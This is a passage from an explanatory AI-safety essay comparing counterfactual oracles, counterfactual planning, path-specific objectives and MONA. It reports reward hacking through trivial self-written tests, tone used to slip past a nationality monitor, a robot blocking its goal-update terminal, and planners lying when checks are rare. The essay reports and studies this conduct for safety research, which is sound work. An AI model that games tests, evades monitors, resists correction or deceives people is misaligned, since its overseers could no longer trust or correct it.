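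In the earlier example of AI companies, the chance of a race was 80 per cent after a forecast of "race" and 30 per cent after "caution". Suppose it is 45 per cent if the companies see no forecast. A counterfactual oracle then forecasts "caution", because that would be right 55 per cent of the time in that case. The oracle doesn't need a prior over its own forecast, whereas LCDT's choice depended on one. The drawback is that the oracle forecasts a world where nobody sees its forecast, which is slightly different from the one its readers live in.

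Designers need to list only the channels through which the answer leaves the system, which is a much shorter list than one of agents. The cut also removes any reason to use the answer to influence buttons, markets or anything else outside. However, the cut covers only the oracle's own answer. Suppose two identical oracles receive the same question, and the device erases one answer while the companies read the other. Under CDT, each oracle treats the other's answer as fixed, but under an acausal theory, each expects the other to answer as it does. "Race" would then be right 80 per cent of the time and "caution" 70 per cent, so both oracles forecast "race" and the forecast is again self-fulfilling.

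A simulated human comes before the cut, so the oracle can adjust him freely. But because real events determine the score, the oracle gains from making him accurate, not from freezing him on an answer the real person wouldn't give. Developers could score predictions of Hugh's answer this way by asking him the question themselves whenever the device erases an answer. This wouldn't work for HCH, because nobody can run it.

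### The system's own software

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposed a general method that also covers counterfactual oracles. The agent plans in a deliberately altered model of the world and then acts in the real one. An LCDT agent does the same in Holtman's account of models B and C. But Holtman's own designs change the agent's future software in the planning model and leave other people unchanged.

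One of these agents has a terminal through which people can improve its reward function. An ordinary agent might interfere with the terminal, because after a change its later self would score lower under the current reward function. Suppose a delivery robot expects 20 points from future deliveries, and there is an even chance that its operators will type in a new goal that stops its later self from pursuing those points. Blocking the terminal loses the robot 1 point now but saves 10 on average, so it blocks the terminal. In the altered planning model, the robot's later software keeps pursuing today's goal whatever anyone types, although the real software would adopt the new goal. The robot therefore expects 20 points whether or not anyone types in a new goal, and it leaves the terminal alone because blocking it would only lose a point.

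Unlike an LCDT agent, this robot can ask somebody to open a door, because its model still includes people's responses. Its planning model may also be less strange. Collman tentatively thought that counterfactual planners use a coherent imaginary world, while LCDT uses an incoherent one. For example, a robot that keeps its old goal is easier to imagine than a person flying a burnt kite.

The same feature allows manipulation. The robot has no motive to deceive the people at the terminal about its goal, but it may lie to a receptionist to get through the door sooner. Holtman warned that deception can still be part of the best plan in an altered world.

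Designers have to identify the agent's own software, which is easy at first because they installed it. It gets harder if the agent can write helper programs or copy itself onto other machines. A simulated Hugh is a further difficulty because he runs inside that software. Replacing the later software in the planning model also removes any Hugh it would have run. But it doesn't remove a Hugh who runs during the present step, so the agent can still influence him in any way that improves its plan.

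### A chosen part of the world

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way for designers to choose which parts of the world an agent must not use as a means. The paper calls a part "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. The agent scores its actions only by effects that do not pass through the delicate part. It assumes that the delicate part is as it would have been under a default action.

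In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and assume by default that it stays the same, the agent calculates no benefit from pushing and takes the long path.

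The agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. In one version, it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because the person is no longer in the way.

If other agents' decisions are made delicate, this method is very close to LCDT, except that the designers choose the default. It also has the same problem with simulations. If the simulated human's answer is delicate, the default plays the role of LCDT's prior, and the imitator again picks the coarse simulation to save computing time, whichever simulation is the default.

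Designers could protect only part of the simulated human, such as the way Hugh weighs his reasons, and leave his memory open to changes. The imitator would then have no incentive to freeze him on one answer, but it could have an incentive to repair his memory if its score depended on matching HCH. LCDT can't separate these effects because it cuts the causal link at Hugh's answer, where they have already combined. But the designers would have to find his reasons and his memory within the computation, which may be harder than recognising him as an agent. Changes to memory aren't always harmless either, as the example of the simulated judge showed.

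Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate part to be stable, so that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They tested this on a simulated news recommender, assuming that users become more interested in whatever they see. Treating the users' preferences as the delicate part slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, which occurred even when the recommendations were random.

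A simulated Hugh is probably much less stable than a voter's opinions. Many competing influences act on the voter, but Hugh has only the memory and time that the imitator gives him. An imitator indifferent to its effects on him may remove both to save computing power.

### Reward from later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind that combines a time limit with somebody else's foresight. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The score for each action is

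r = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Training makes each action more or less likely based on that action's score and passes no reward back from later steps.

The method targets strategies in which an early step looks acceptable but sets up an undeserved reward later. In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass. Another model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward of up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as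 much as the reward for the program.

Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained the model ten times with each method. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it much.

After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test, and leaving out the sorting command also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. A model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the experiment, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that were not used in training.

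This result depends partly on the grader. Daniel Filan, interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, objected that a trivial test can be just as correct as a thorough one, so MONA gives the model no clear reason to avoid trivial tests. Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured thorough tests a little despite its instructions, much as a human would find ten identical tests odd. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. Both training methods used the same grader, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain why the model trained with MONA preferred good tests once it had no reason to prefer easy ones.

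A second experiment is closer to the problem of simulated agents. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers defined the correct decision so that it always followed nationality but agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

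Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit. The model learned to use a more doubtful tone when describing applicants it should reject, which conveyed their nationality without alerting a monitor that checked for mentions of it. MONA roughly reached the limit, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The researchers then changed the approval calculation by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for the copy's decision as the summary's approval. The model being trained no longer had a reason to help its own later self, but it could still influence the frozen copy. It again learned to hide nationality in the tone, and the copy's decisions followed it. The match with a simulated Hugh isn't exact, because the frozen copy ran in the training procedure and wasn't part of the model's own computation. But the result does show a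 myopic system learning to influence another decision-maker whose output sets its score.

### Agents within a single step

Most of these rules don't require a list of agents. A path-specific objective is a partial exception, because designers who want to protect people have to identify them, or the relevant parts of them. It is also the only one of the five rules that can directly protect a human simulated within one step, provided the designers can find that human in the computation.

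None of the rules makes a simulated agent obey it. Suppose a counterfactual oracle runs a planner that has a goal of its own. The device erases one answer in a hundred. A false answer is worth 5 points to the planner if people read it, but the planner loses 100 points if developers check an erased answer and replace the planner. Lying is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 points on average, so the planner lies, even though the oracle gains nothing from the effect on readers. The oracle would replace the planner if it predicted the lie, since it would lose accuracy on the erased answer, but it may not predict the lie if the planner has always been accurate.

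One definition of myopia, written for imitators, makes this exemption explicit. Many systems generate several candidates and select one. The definition counts a selection process as a decision point if the candidate it selects could become the system's final output, and it requires every decision point to ignore long-term consequences. A process that selects among a simulated human's thoughts is exempt, because humans care about the future and the imitator has to predict them.

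This approach requires a list of decision points instead of a list of agents, and that list is harder to draw up for an imitator of HCH. The simulated human's chosen answer may become the final output. If so, the process he uses to choose it is a decision point and must be myopic. An accurate simulation of a far-sighted human would not meet this requirement. The definition also works best if candidate answers and information about the human stay clearly separate, but a neural network may mix them.

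MONA suggests a different way to limit influence inside the computation, which is to make the steps shorter. It acknowledges that its method can't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected result. MONA recommends steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

For an imitator, each adjustment to a simulated human could be a separate step. The imitator in the earlier example skipped a useful note under LCDT to save 0.05 points. Under MONA, an overseer who valued the note at 0.4 points would give the imitator a reason to write it. The overseer could also disapprove of freezing Hugh. This handles both sides of the dilemma without tags, as long as the overseer can tell helpful adjustments from harmful ones.

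That condition is hard to meet because even the ten-level version of HCH contains 1.1 billion person-days of thought. An overseer who spent one minute reviewing each person-day would need about 2,100 years without a break. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting the overseer delegate to a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, but warn that the predictor might reward a trick without telling the overseer about it. The overseer also has to see an adjustment to judge it. If the simulated Hugh runs entirely within one pass through a neural network, the only step the overseer can judge is the final answer.
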